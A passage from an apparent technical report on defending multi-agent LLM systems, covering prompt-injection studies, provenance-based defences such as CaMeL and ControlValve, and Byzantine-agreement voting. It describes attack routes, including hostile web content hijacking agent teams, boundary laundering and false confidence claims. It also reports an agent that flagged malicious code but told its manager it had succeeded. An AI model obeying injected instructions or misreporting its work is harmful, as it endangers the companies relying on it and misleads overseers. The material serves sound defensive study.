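In *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1981), Snyder defined theft as obtaining a right without any of its original holders granting it. That is what happened here, because the payment agent never granted its right. Snyder also showed how to find the smallest number of agents that must take part. In this case two must, the manager and the maintenance agent. The web reader only receives the right, but the attacker would also have to control the web reader to use the right there.

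An attacker who only wants to spend money doesn't need the right to reach the web reader. After the first step, the maintenance agent already has it.

| Agents the attacker controls | Can one of them obtain the payment right? |
|---|---|
| **Web reader, manager, or both** | No |
| **Maintenance agent** | Yes, by taking it |
| **Payment agent** | It already has the right |
| **Manager and maintenance agent** | Yes, and they can pass it to the web reader |

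The maintenance agent is therefore as dangerous as the payment agent. If an employee renews the credentials instead, the company can remove the "take" arrow. No chain then connects the payment agent to any other agent, so the payment right cannot spread even if the attacker controls them all.

This guarantee covers permissions but not authority, because the manager can still ask the payment agent to pay, and the web reader can still mislead the manager. Bishop and Snyder added rules for information flow in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979). Such rules can show that the web reader's words reach the payment agent, but not how likely the payment agent is to act on them. Researchers have to measure that likelihood because it depends on the models.

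### How readily agents obey one another

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether a hostile web page or file could lead a team of agents to run harmful code. They tested teams built with the software packages AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, using four models from OpenAI and Google. The user innocently asked the agents to look at the content, and the attack targeted the status reports the agents used to coordinate their work. They ran the test ten times for each combination of software, model and wording.

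In the main web test, the agent teams ran the harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged over models. The exact figures are uncertain because simple averages of the success rates reported for each model are higher, from about 48% to 77%. Individual combinations ranged from 2% to 100%. Injection texts from earlier research succeeded in at most 1% of attempts.

One agent's refusal didn't always protect the team. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the agent that read files wrote some itself and labelled it dangerous. A third agent then ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the manager, which ordered it to run the code.

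The models date from 2024, and newer ones resist known attacks much better. The experiment still shows that testing each agent separately can give a poor estimate of what the team will do.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared how 18 models responded to the same kinds of malicious command from different sources. An attack counted as successful if the agent installed and ran malware.

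| Source of the command | Models that obeyed at least once |
|---|---|
| **The user** | 17 of 18 |
| **A document the agent retrieved** | 15 of 18 |
| **Another agent** | 18 of 18 |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the totals. They tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if it obeyed once, so the table doesn't distinguish a model that obeyed once from one that always obeyed. The difference between users and agents comes from a single model. The receiving agent was also assigned to carry out the other agent's instructions, so its obedience may reflect that role more than any special trust in other agents.

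Three models refused the command whenever they found it in a document but ran it when another agent passed it on. A company that tests its agents only against malicious commands in documents could miss this weakness.

Lupinacci and colleagues also gave three of the models narrower tools. When the receiving agent could only test a network connection, the attack through another agent failed on all three, because the receiving agent extracted the network address and ignored the rest. The attack succeeded on all three when the receiving agent had a file-search tool that could also start other programs. Developers applying least privilege therefore have to consider everything a tool can do, including options its ordinary use never needs.

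### A claimed reduction from 31.2% to 4.2%

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a study for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, report that layered controls reduced successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. They tried 14 types of attack on a system of six agents, which included an orchestrator (a manager agent), a coding agent and a compliance agent. Their four controls were:

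- **Signed messages with a record of origin**, which reduced injections between agents by 91%.
- **Cleaning of text at the boundaries between agents**, which reduced injections through tool results by 78%.
- **Separate tool permissions for each role**, which eliminated the cases in which an agent gained extra privileges.
- **Detection of unusual messages**, which caught 84% of attacks that tried to spread through the orchestrator.

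The 4.2% success rate is hard to interpret because neither the study's abstract nor its slides name the models or give the number of attempts. If it came from two successes in 48 attempts, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Paul and Nandy report that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more than 85% of the time against single defences, but they don't say whether the 4.2% comes from attackers who had adapted to all four.

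The effects of the separate controls are also easy to overestimate. A hijacked web reader can sign false content with a valid key, so the manager would need a record of where the content came from, which could warn it. The most believable result is that extra privileges were eliminated, because an agent can't directly use a tool that the system doesn't give it.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

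A manager that never reads the supplier's text can't take instructions from it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called CaMeL, which uses one model to plan the work and another to read untrusted text. For example, an employee might ask a single CaMeL agent to buy a monitor from supplier 17 if it costs at most $400.

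1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the quote, finds the price, compares it with $400 and pays.
2. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program. It fetches the supplier's page and stores the text in a variable without showing it to the privileged model.
3. To find the price, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and only returns a value, in this case a number.
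4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these labels record where the value came from and who may read it. If the program adds tax to the price, the total is still labelled as coming from the supplier's page.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the call and the labels on its inputs, and allows or denies it. For example, a policy could refuse any payment whose payee came from a web page.

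A hostile sentence on the page may make the quarantined model return $399 instead of $300, but it cannot add a second payment, because the program was complete before either model read the page.

CaMeL's labels are called "capabilities", but they work differently from Hardy's tokens. A token lets its holder use a resource, while CaMeL's interpreter uses a label to determine what the program may do with a value.

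The page can still influence which of the planned steps the program takes. If the program pays supplier 18 whenever supplier 17 costs too much, supplier 17's page helps determine who gets the money. The policies are meant to limit such influence, and somebody has to write a suitable one for each tool.

### What CaMeL costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against an attacker who kept revising the attack text but could see only whether each attempt had worked. On one model, a filter that had stopped every standard attack let through 28% of the revised ones. CaMeL, which tracks where information came from, was the most effective defence overall. Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an attack doesn't help against this kind of system, provided that its policies are correct.

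CaMeL also caused the largest drop in completed ordinary tasks on four of the five models. In the *ToolFence* (2026) tests, it was significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add a prompt, partly because the quarantined model needs extra calls to read untrusted text.

Planning in advance causes much of the loss of usefulness. Some requests leave the actions to outside content, such as "do everything on the to-do list at this address". CaMeL's privileged model can't write a full program for this request because it isn't allowed to read the list. If it could, anyone able to edit the list could give it instructions. Requests of this kind were also the most dangerous in Ma and colleagues' tests. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, standard attacks succeeded in 87.5% of them, compared with 64% or less for requests that specified the action.

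*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out two gaps in CaMeL, one in how it handles input and one in its output. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it offers little protection if an attacker tricks an employee into pasting in a hostile one. Its final answer may also repeat a hostile sentence from a document, and the person reading the answer may act on it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a form of noninterference for a mathematical model of systems like CaMeL, but it also identifies information flows that CaMeL's actual interpreter can miss. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to false, then changes it to true only if the supplier's page contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the program never makes the change, and the interpreter may still label "urgent" as trusted even though its value depends on the page. A policy that relies on the label could then give the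 wrong result.

### CaMeL between agents

If all seven purchasing agents use CaMeL, the manager's privileged model never receives the web reader's reply. But the manager's program may insert that reply into a message to an analyst, such as "Work out a fair price for this quote" followed by the quote. The analyst treats the manager as its user, so the analyst's privileged model receives the whole message, including any instruction hidden in the quote.

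In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They demonstrated it with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. A user asked for a Slack message to a colleague summarizing job applicants. A hostile instruction in the database caused the notification agent to also email the applicants' details to an outsider. The other two agents ran exactly the same programs as they did without the attack.

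They prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool can fail in this way, even if every agent is secure by itself. The proof assumes that an agent can pass a tool's result to the user and can use the result of one call in a later call to another agent.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message to an agent into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects the message if any part of the instruction depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model can write a program that uses the values, but the model can't read them. Each value keeps the label that records its source, so the analyst's interpreter can still trace the price to the supplier's page.

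Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and tried 949 attacks on each model with each defence.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
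| **Average** | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent accounts for nearly all of the improvement. About nine attacks still succeeded across the five models, all involving boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped them all, as expected from its design. But these were standard attacks, and an attacker who knew the defence might look for gaps in the interpreter that multi-CaMeL inherits from CaMeL. The finding that no attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5 also calls for caution. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

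The researchers measured usefulness on tasks that included 112 from industrial maintenance. Using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. These results suggest that the method may prevent fewer tasks from being completed as models improve. One of the researchers also helped design CaMeL, so independent tests would be useful.

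Most failures occurred because an agent had to commit to a program before seeing the data. In some runs, a lower-level agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates instead. The agent above it carried on because its program had no step to check the dates.

The experiments used no policies on data, so they show only that an attacker couldn't add new steps. They also cover only hierarchies in which each agent has one superior. If the four analysts discussed prices among themselves, every message between them would need the same separation, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave that problem open.

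### Restricting who may call whom with ControlValve

ControlValve lets agents read one another's messages but restricts the order in which they can act. Jha, Triedman and colleagues proposed it in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). They had found that attackers could get past defences in which a language model, even an advanced one, checks whether each message between agents serves the user's goal. Agents sometimes need to take unexpected steps to be useful, and a checker with only partial information can't reliably distinguish those steps from hostile ones.

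ControlValve works in three steps:

1. It generates a graph of the permitted calls between agents.
2. It generates a rule for each permitted call, describing the circumstances in which the call is appropriate.
3. While the agents work, it blocks any call that isn't in the graph or that breaks its rule.

For a monitor purchase, the graph might let the manager call the web reader, then the analysts, and then the payment agent once. A hijacked web reader couldn't call the payment agent directly, and a hijacked manager couldn't call it a second time. This would stop many attacks that rely on calling an agent the task doesn't need.

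The permitted call to the payment agent could still contain the wrong price, because the graph restricts which agents act and in what order, but not everything in their messages. The accompanying rule might catch the wrong price, but a rule such as "pay only a reasonable price" may need a language model to judge whether it is met, and the attacker can try to mislead that model. The graph itself may also permit unnecessary calls that an attacker can exploit, or omit calls that the agents need to recover when a website is down.

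CaMeL offers stronger protection against hostile text because the privileged model never reads it. ControlValve interferes less with agents that need to read a result before deciding what to say next. A company could use multi-CaMeL for payments and ControlValve for research tasks whose steps are hard to program in advance.

### The Rule of Two

A designer may want a quicker test than a full analysis of authority. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three powers and recommends that an agent have no more than two of them in one session:

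- It can process untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's main example is an email assistant. An attacker could send it a message with instructions to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. This attack works only if the assistant has all three powers, so the developer can prevent it by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, denying it access to private data, or having a person approve what it sends. An agent's powers can also change during a session. It might, for example, search the web without any private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

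Checking each agent against the rule separately can miss untrusted input that reaches it through other agents. In this system, each agent seems to have only two powers. The web reader processes untrusted input and contacts websites, but has no private data. The analysts see the quote and the purchase history, but can't act outside the company. The payment agent can access a sensitive system and change something, but reads only the manager's messages. However, the manager's message depends on the supplier's page, so the payment agent also processes untrusted input, which gives it a third power. Using CaMeL in each agent misses boundary laundering for the same reason.

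Many useful agents need all three powers. An email assistant, for example, has to read strangers' messages, search the inbox and send replies. For tasks that need all three, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check. It acknowledges that the rule will fit some popular uses badly, such as background work where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a replacement for it.

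The rule limits how many powers an agent has, but not how much damage each power can do. A payment agent with unrestricted access to the bank and one with a macaroon for a single order both have the power to change something, but the first could lose far more money. When a task needs all three powers, the company can often restrict one of them instead of removing it. The macaroon for order 52 lets the payment agent pay only supplier 17, and at most $400. If a fair price is $300, a false quote can cost the company at most $100.

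## Outvoting compromised agents

Even with the macaroon, a false quote can cost the company $100. To avoid that loss, the company needs the honest analysts' prices to prevail over the false ones. How many liars the honest analysts can outvote depends on who counts the votes.

The problem is fairly easy if the manager takes the median of the analysts' prices and the attacker cannot compromise the manager. Each analyst sends a single price, and only to the manager. If at most *f* analysts lie and there are at least 2*f* + 1 analysts in total, most of the prices are honest, so the median falls within the range of the honest prices. Four analysts can therefore tolerate one liar.

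If the attacker may control the manager, the analysts have to agree on the price among themselves. Each analyst has to decide what to believe when the messages they receive may be false. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement.

### Agreeing without a trusted counter

A procedure for Byzantine agreement has to meet three conditions, whatever the compromised agents do:

- **Agreement:** all honest agents decide on the same value.
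- **Validity:** if all honest agents start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- **Termination:** every honest agent eventually decides.

Without the validity condition, the analysts could always agree by ignoring the quote and answering "zero". But validity also means that if a false quote has led every honest analyst to the wrong price of $940, a correct procedure has to return $940.

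The main difficulty is equivocation, which means sending conflicting messages to different recipients. A lying analyst can report $300 to one colleague and $940 to another, and neither colleague can see what the other received.

### Three agents and one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that three agents cannot tolerate one liar if they don't sign their messages. Suppose the manager tells analysts A and B whether to buy a monitor, and A and B then tell each other what they heard. The honest analysts must make the same decision, and if the manager is honest, they must follow its instruction.

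| Who lies | Manager tells A | Manager tells B | B tells A it heard | A tells B it heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | Buy | Buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| **The manager** | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| **A** | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |

When B lies, A hears "buy" from the manager and "don't buy" from B. The manager is honest, so A has to buy. When the manager lies, A hears the same two messages, so A buys again.

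B faces the same problem in reverse. It hears "don't buy" from the manager and "buy" from A whether A or the manager is lying. It must refuse to buy when A lies, so it also refuses when the manager lies. So when the manager lies, A buys and B doesn't, which breaks the agreement condition. More rounds of messages don't help, because a liar can work out what an honest agent in its supposed position would say next.

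### How many agents, rounds and connections

The same argument rules out any group of 3*f* agents with *f* liars. If a procedure worked for such a group, three agents could each simulate *f* of its members and so tolerate one liar, which is impossible. The group therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 agents. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) explains this condition as giving the honest agents a strict majority, but 2*f* + 1 agents would be enough for that. The other *f* are needed because liars can tell different agents different things.

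Four agents can tolerate one liar with a simple procedure. The manager sends a price to three analysts, each analyst passes it on to the other two, and each takes the most common of the three prices it has heard. If an honest manager sends $300, a lying analyst can falsify only one of the three prices that each honest analyst holds. If a lying manager sends $300 to two analysts and $940 to the third, all the analysts are honest and pass on what they heard. They all hold the same three prices and choose $300. (If all three prices differ, they can use a default fixed in advance, such as buying nothing.)

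This procedure takes two rounds. With *f* liars, any procedure that makes no random choices needs at least *f* + 1 rounds in the worst case. After *f* + 1 rounds, a message relayed by a different agent in each round has passed through at least one honest agent, which will have sent it to everyone else. Tolerating two liars takes seven agents and three rounds.

The agents also need enough connections. The connectivity of a network, written κ, is the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut off some of the others. Anand and Pappas give the condition *f* < κ/2 for networks in which some agents can't write to each other directly. This guarantees at least 2*f* + 1 separate paths between any two agents. A sender can send a copy of its message along each path, and the recipient can believe the majority because the liars can corrupt at most *f* copies.

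The purchasing system fails this condition. Its analysts can write only to the manager, so removing the manager cuts them off from one another, which makes κ 1. At that value the condition allows no liars, and adding analysts would not change that.

### What signatures change

A recipient usually knows who sent a message directly to it. A digital signature also lets it prove to others who wrote the message.

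With signatures, three agents can tolerate one liar. To claim that the manager said "don't buy", B has to show A a message with the manager's signature, which B cannot forge. If the manager signs two conflicting instructions, A and B can exchange them, see that the manager lied, and both use the default.

When each analyst starts with its own price and messages are signed, agreement requires only 2*f* + 1 analysts, enough for the honest ones to be a majority. The connectivity only has to be greater than *f*, since one path without a liar can carry a signed message intact. Signatures do not reduce the number of rounds, which remains *f* + 1.

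The lower number of agents is enough only if messages arrive within a known time. Without a time limit, an agent cannot tell a compromised agent that stays silent from an honest one that is slow, so it may have to decide after hearing from only *n* − *f* agents. Compromised agents can then sign one price for some honest agents and another for the rest before the two groups compare what they received. Preventing this again requires 3*f* + 1 agents, unless each agent has a small tamper-proof component.

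| Who counts the votes | Agents needed | For one liar | For two liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A trusted manager** | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **The analysts, with signatures and a time limit** | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **The analysts, with signatures but no time limit** | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **The analysts, without signatures** | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 |

### Counting models instead of analysts

These numbers are based on the assumption that all analysts are equally likely to be compromised together. If the company knows which analysts share a model, it can instead apply the condition for adversary structures. Without signatures, this condition requires that no three sets of agents the attacker might control together include every agent.

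If the attacker can compromise one model at a time, a group of four analysts fails this condition when two of them share a model. A group of six meets it when only two share a model, even though a plain bound of *f* = 2 would require seven analysts.

But six analysts are not enough if they run on only three models, with two analysts on each, because the sets {A, B}, {C, D} and {E, F} cover everyone. Adding more analysts on the same three models would not help against this attacker, even if there were a hundred, but four analysts on four different models would satisfy the condition.

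### Dropping the highest and lowest values

Analysts agreeing on a price don't need to match to the cent, so they can use a simpler method called a trimming filter. Each analyst collects everyone's values, drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest, and averages the rest.

Suppose at most two of seven analysts lie. The honest ones propose $290, $295, $300, $305 and $310, and the liars propose $940 and $960. The average of all seven prices is about $486. An analyst who drops the two highest and two lowest prices is left with $300, $305 and $310, which average $305.

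No price that survives the filter can be higher than every honest price. If such a price survived, the two prices dropped above it would also be false, which would make three liars. The same reasoning applies to low prices.

The liars can also send different prices, $100 and $110, to another analyst. That analyst keeps $290, $295 and $300, and gets $295. The two analysts are now $10 apart, while the honest prices originally differed by up to $20. If everyone repeats the procedure with their new prices, the honest analysts move closer together until they agree as closely as they need to.

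The attacker still has some influence. Without liars, the average would have been $300, so he moved the first analyst's price by $5. If the honest prices had been $200, $250, $300, $350 and $400, the same attack would have moved it by $50. The filter confines him to the range of honest prices, so it protects the company best when honest analysts already nearly agree.

In a network with missing connections, each agent can trim only what its neighbours send. Two camps of honest agents might then each discard the other's values as extreme and never converge. To prevent this, the network must ensure that for any two such camps, some agent in one of them hears from at least *f* + 1 agents outside it. (The full condition also has to hold after removing any *f* agents, because those might be the liars.)

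### When language models negotiate

These procedures work because honest agents follow exact rules. Some researchers have instead given language models only general instructions and asked them to reach agreement by exchanging proposals.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any of them. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a justification and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

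Even without attackers, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% versus 33.3%). Warning the agents that attackers might be present, when there were none, lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and doubled the time it took to agree.

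Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four attackers to eight honest agents. The groups agreed less often, mostly because they ran out of time. They rarely settled on a wrong number. The stopping rule may explain some of this. With four attackers, the eight honest agents make up exactly two-thirds of the group, so a single hesitant one could keep the game going.

These attackers could not send conflicting messages to different agents, and the groups with one, two or three attackers had more than the 3*f* + 1 agents that theory requires to tolerate *f* attackers. The failures do not contradict the theory, which shows only that a suitable procedure exists, not that a model asked to cooperate will find it.

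Anand and Pappas tested whether a trimming filter would help in a similar game. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, and added attackers that tried to pull the group towards high or low numbers. A program removed the extreme proposals before each honest agent saw them, and the agent then chose its next number freely.

With two attackers, the honest agents agreed in 10% of trials without the filter and in 100% with it. Each figure comes from ten trials at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The filter clearly helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, since further tests with two attackers and no filter, some with more rounds, gave agreement rates between 20% and 70%.

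The filter also worked when Anand and Pappas set it to allow for six attackers but included fewer. With no attackers, the filter raised agreement from 60% to 100%, so some of its benefit comes from removing honest agents' stray proposals.

More surprisingly, the filter continued to work when there were too many attackers for the 3*f* + 1 bound. Exceeding the bound means only that some attack can succeed, and these attackers did not find one. They didn't know about the filter and proposed extreme numbers, which it is designed to catch. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed within the range of the honest agents' numbers could evade it.

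### A claim of six malicious agents in seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven LLM agents can give reliable answers when six are malicious, far more than the classical limit of two.

The "malicious" agents in these experiments were weaker models that tried to answer correctly. In one setup, the honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and the other six on GPT-3.5-turbo. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per subject on which strong models do well and weak ones often fail. In their initial tests on mathematics, between 63% and 71% of all first answers were right, so the six malicious agents must have been right more than half the time, even if the honest agent never made a mistake.

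Whether the 3*f* + 1 bound applies also depends on the task, because the bound is for agents that cannot tell which of two proposals is better. Agents can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so one agent with a good solution may persuade six others that were mistaken. It would not persuade an attacker, who already knows that his own answer is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues also propose a voting rule, CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to confident agents. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. One version asks each model how confident it is. The other estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier trained to predict whether its answers are correct. When all the agents could communicate, the classifier version raised the share of correct answers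 from 14% (the honest agent alone) to 100%. With the version that asks the models, the group was right on only 30% of safety questions.

An attacker who writes an agent's messages can claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this with four strong agents, two weaker ones and one attacker who always reported full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with all seven agents connected, CP-WBFT reduced average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%. The strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% because they replaced correct answers with the attacker's.

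The rule did no better in tests by Wang and colleagues, in which the attacker controlled two of ten agents and could see the honest agents' answers. The attacker designed the messages to defeat a different voting rule, but they still made the final answer wrong in 43% to 94% of tasks when the agents stated their own confidence, and in 53% to 83% when a trained model estimated it. Six honest but weak agents harmed this rule less than two hostile ones did.

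| Study | Compromised agents | What they did | What counted as success for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Berdoz and colleagues** | 1 to 4, with 8 honest | Tried to disrupt agreement, with the same message to everyone | Honest agents agreed on one of their starting numbers |
| **Anand and Pappas** | Various numbers, with 15 honest | Pushed towards high or low numbers | Honest agents ended with the same number |
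| **Zheng and colleagues** | 6 of 7 | Answered sincerely, using a weaker model | Answers were correct |
| **Lee and colleagues** | 1 of 7, plus 2 weaker models | Claimed full confidence | Answers were correct |
| **Wang and colleagues** | 2 of 10 | Sent answers refined over many attempts | The final answer was not corrupted |

Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus, a method in which each agent judges its neighbours' answers itself. The agent scores its own answer and every answer it receives. It discards up to *F* of the answers that score worse than its own, where *F* is the assumed number of unreliable neighbours, and uses the rest to revise its answer.

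On the common-sense questions, average accuracy stayed at 69.5% under attack. Across all six combinations of question set and network, the change in accuracy ranged from −2.8 to +3.0 percentage points. The method therefore protected the agents from the attacker but did little to improve their answers. It also requires many more model calls, since *n* agents make *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls over *T* rounds. Seven agents would make 49 calls in three rounds, compared with seven if each answered once.

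Lee and colleagues prove that if the network has enough connections, the answers an agent keeps will score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This doesn't guarantee that the answers are true, because a false answer can survive if it looks convincing to the scoring model. The attacker might also include an instruction to give a high score, since the model has to read the attacker's text to score it.

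### Choosing among written answers

A trimming filter only works on values that can be ordered, but many agents return paragraphs of text. Wang and colleagues designed SecMAS, an aggregation rule that measures how similar the answers are and chooses one that resembles many others. It adapts a rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017 for combining numerical updates in machine learning.

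An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors pointing in similar directions. The rule compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With *m* agents, of whom at most *f* are malicious, it works in three steps:

1. For each answer, find the *m* − *f* − 2 other answers most similar to it.
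2. Add up those similarities to get the answer's score.
3. Choose the answer with the highest score.

With ten agents and *f* = 2, the rule adds up six similarities for each answer. Suppose the honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.3 to a false answer that both attackers send. An honest answer then scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A false answer scores 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, because only one of its six similarities can come from the other attacker's identical answer and the other five have to come from honest answers.

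When two of the ten agents were malicious, attacks on SecMAS succeeded in at most 2% of tasks in each of the five subjects, even when the attacker knew the rule, the manager's model and all the honest answers. Under the same conditions, a rule that used several language models as judges gave a wrong final answer in 90% to 94% of tasks. SecMAS also performed well with three malicious agents in ten. It became vulnerable when the designers set *f* to 1 although there were two attackers.

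These are strong results, but one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote the tasks and reference answers, helped the attacker improve his messages and judged whether he had succeeded. A second model checked the reference answers. The attacker's false answers were also very different from the truth, with a similarity of only about 0.3 to the system's final answers when there was no attack.

A false price could be much harder to detect. "A fair price for this monitor is $300" and "A fair price for this monitor is $940" differ only in the number, and an embedding model may give them nearly identical vectors. The purchasing company would do better to have its analysts return plain numbers and to apply a trimming filter to those numbers.

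### What the SecMAS guarantee requires

Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for SecMAS. It rests on an assumption about honest agents, which is that their answers are usually very close to the truth. For every ε between 0 and 1, the probability that an honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct answer must be greater than

1 − exp(−ε² / 2σ²),

where σ measures how much honest answers stray. A smaller σ means more reliable agents.

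Theorem 1 then states that, with probability greater than 1 − *m* exp(−ε² / 2σ²), the chosen answer has a similarity to the correct one above 1 − *C*²ε, where

*C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2) / (*m* − 2*f* − 1)).

For ten agents and *f* = 2, *C* = 1 + 2√(6/5) ≈ 3.19, so the bound is about 1 − 10.2ε. The proof shows that a false answer can win only by resembling an honest one:

1. Suppose every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the truth. Any two honest answers then have a similarity above 1 − 4ε to each other.
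2. Every honest answer therefore scores more than 6(1 − 4ε), so a false answer has to score more than that to win.
3. At most one of the false answer's six neighbours can be the other attacker's, so at least five are honest. The false answer can reach the required score only if its similarity to one of them is above 1 − 4.8ε.
4. That honest answer is itself close to the truth, which puts the false answer's similarity to the truth above 1 − 10.2ε.

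The reasoning is sound, but it relies on a strong assumption. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the chosen answer has a similarity above 0.5 to the truth, a modest target given that the false answers in the tests had a similarity of about 0.3. To keep 1 − 10.2ε above 0.5, ε can be at most 0.049. For 95% confidence, 10 exp(−ε² / 2σ²) can be at most 0.05, so σ can be at most about 0.015.

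With σ at 0.015, at least half of all honest answers must have a similarity above 0.98 to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues describe the similarities they measured as concentrated around "a relatively high value". This supports the general idea behind the assumption, but the guarantee requires values extremely close to 1. Even without an attack, the final answers of their complete systems had an average similarity to the truth of only about 0.78. If individual honest answers were no closer than that, ε would be 0.22 and the bound would be about −1.2, which guarantees nothing because cosine similarity can never fall below −1.

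The assumption also implies that honest agents almost never make large mistakes. With the same σ, an honest answer would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a similarity below 0.9. An analyst that badly misprices one quote in twenty is far less reliable than that. The evidence that SecMAS works therefore comes mainly from the experiments. Wang and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed when the quality of honest answers varies widely.

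Wang and colleagues found that designers who don't know how many attackers to expect can set *f* to *m*/2 − 1 with little effect on the quality of the answers. But this setting weakens the guarantee. With ten agents, *f* is 4, *C* is 5, and the bound falls to 1 − 25ε.

SecMAS still depends on an uncompromised manager. The company could reduce this dependence by moving the vote from the manager to a short program with no language model. The program would collect the analysts' prices directly, trim them, and send the gateway a maximum price for the order. Like the gateway, it would be small enough to check thoroughly.

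### Does the theory apply to random agents?

Language models choose their words partly at random, whereas the classical results, as several of these papers point out, assume agents that follow fixed rules. Someone might conclude from this that the classical theory does not apply to LLM agents at all.

The Byzantine model covers compromised agents that behave randomly, because it allows a compromised agent to do anything. Honest agents can't use randomness to avoid the need for 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* compromised ones, as the example with the manager and two analysts shows. Let *q* be the highest probability that a randomised procedure fails, across all choices of which agent lies.

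- When B lies, A must buy with probability at least 1 − *q*.
- When A lies, B must refuse with probability at least 1 − *q*.
- When the manager lies, A and B see the same messages as in those two cases. The probability that A buys and B refuses is therefore at least 1 − 2*q*.

That last outcome is a failure, so its probability can be at most *q*. It follows that 1 − 2*q* ≤ *q*, and *q* is at least 1/3. Without signatures, no procedure for three agents can succeed more than two-thirds of the time against every possible liar, however cleverly it uses randomness. (Randomness does help with speed, as some randomised procedures need far fewer than *f* + 1 rounds on average.)

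The classical guarantees apply when honest agents follow the procedure, which a prompted model may not do. The simplest solution is to let the model work out a price and have ordinary code exchange, trim and average the prices. The guarantees then cover everything after the model's answer, however randomly the model arrived at it.

Random mistakes still matter, because the filter can't distinguish an honest analyst's wild error from a lie. Suppose seven analysts use a filter with *f* = 2, one of them is compromised, and each of the other six badly misprices one quote in twenty, independently. The probability that at least two of the six misprice the same quote is 1 − 0.95⁶ − 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵, or about 3.3%. If the compromised analyst also submits a bad price, those quotes would have more than two bad prices, and one of them could survive the filter. The company should therefore choose *f*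 to cover the analysts it expects to make mistakes as well as those it expects an attacker to control.

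## Giving every agent a small part that cannot be corrupted

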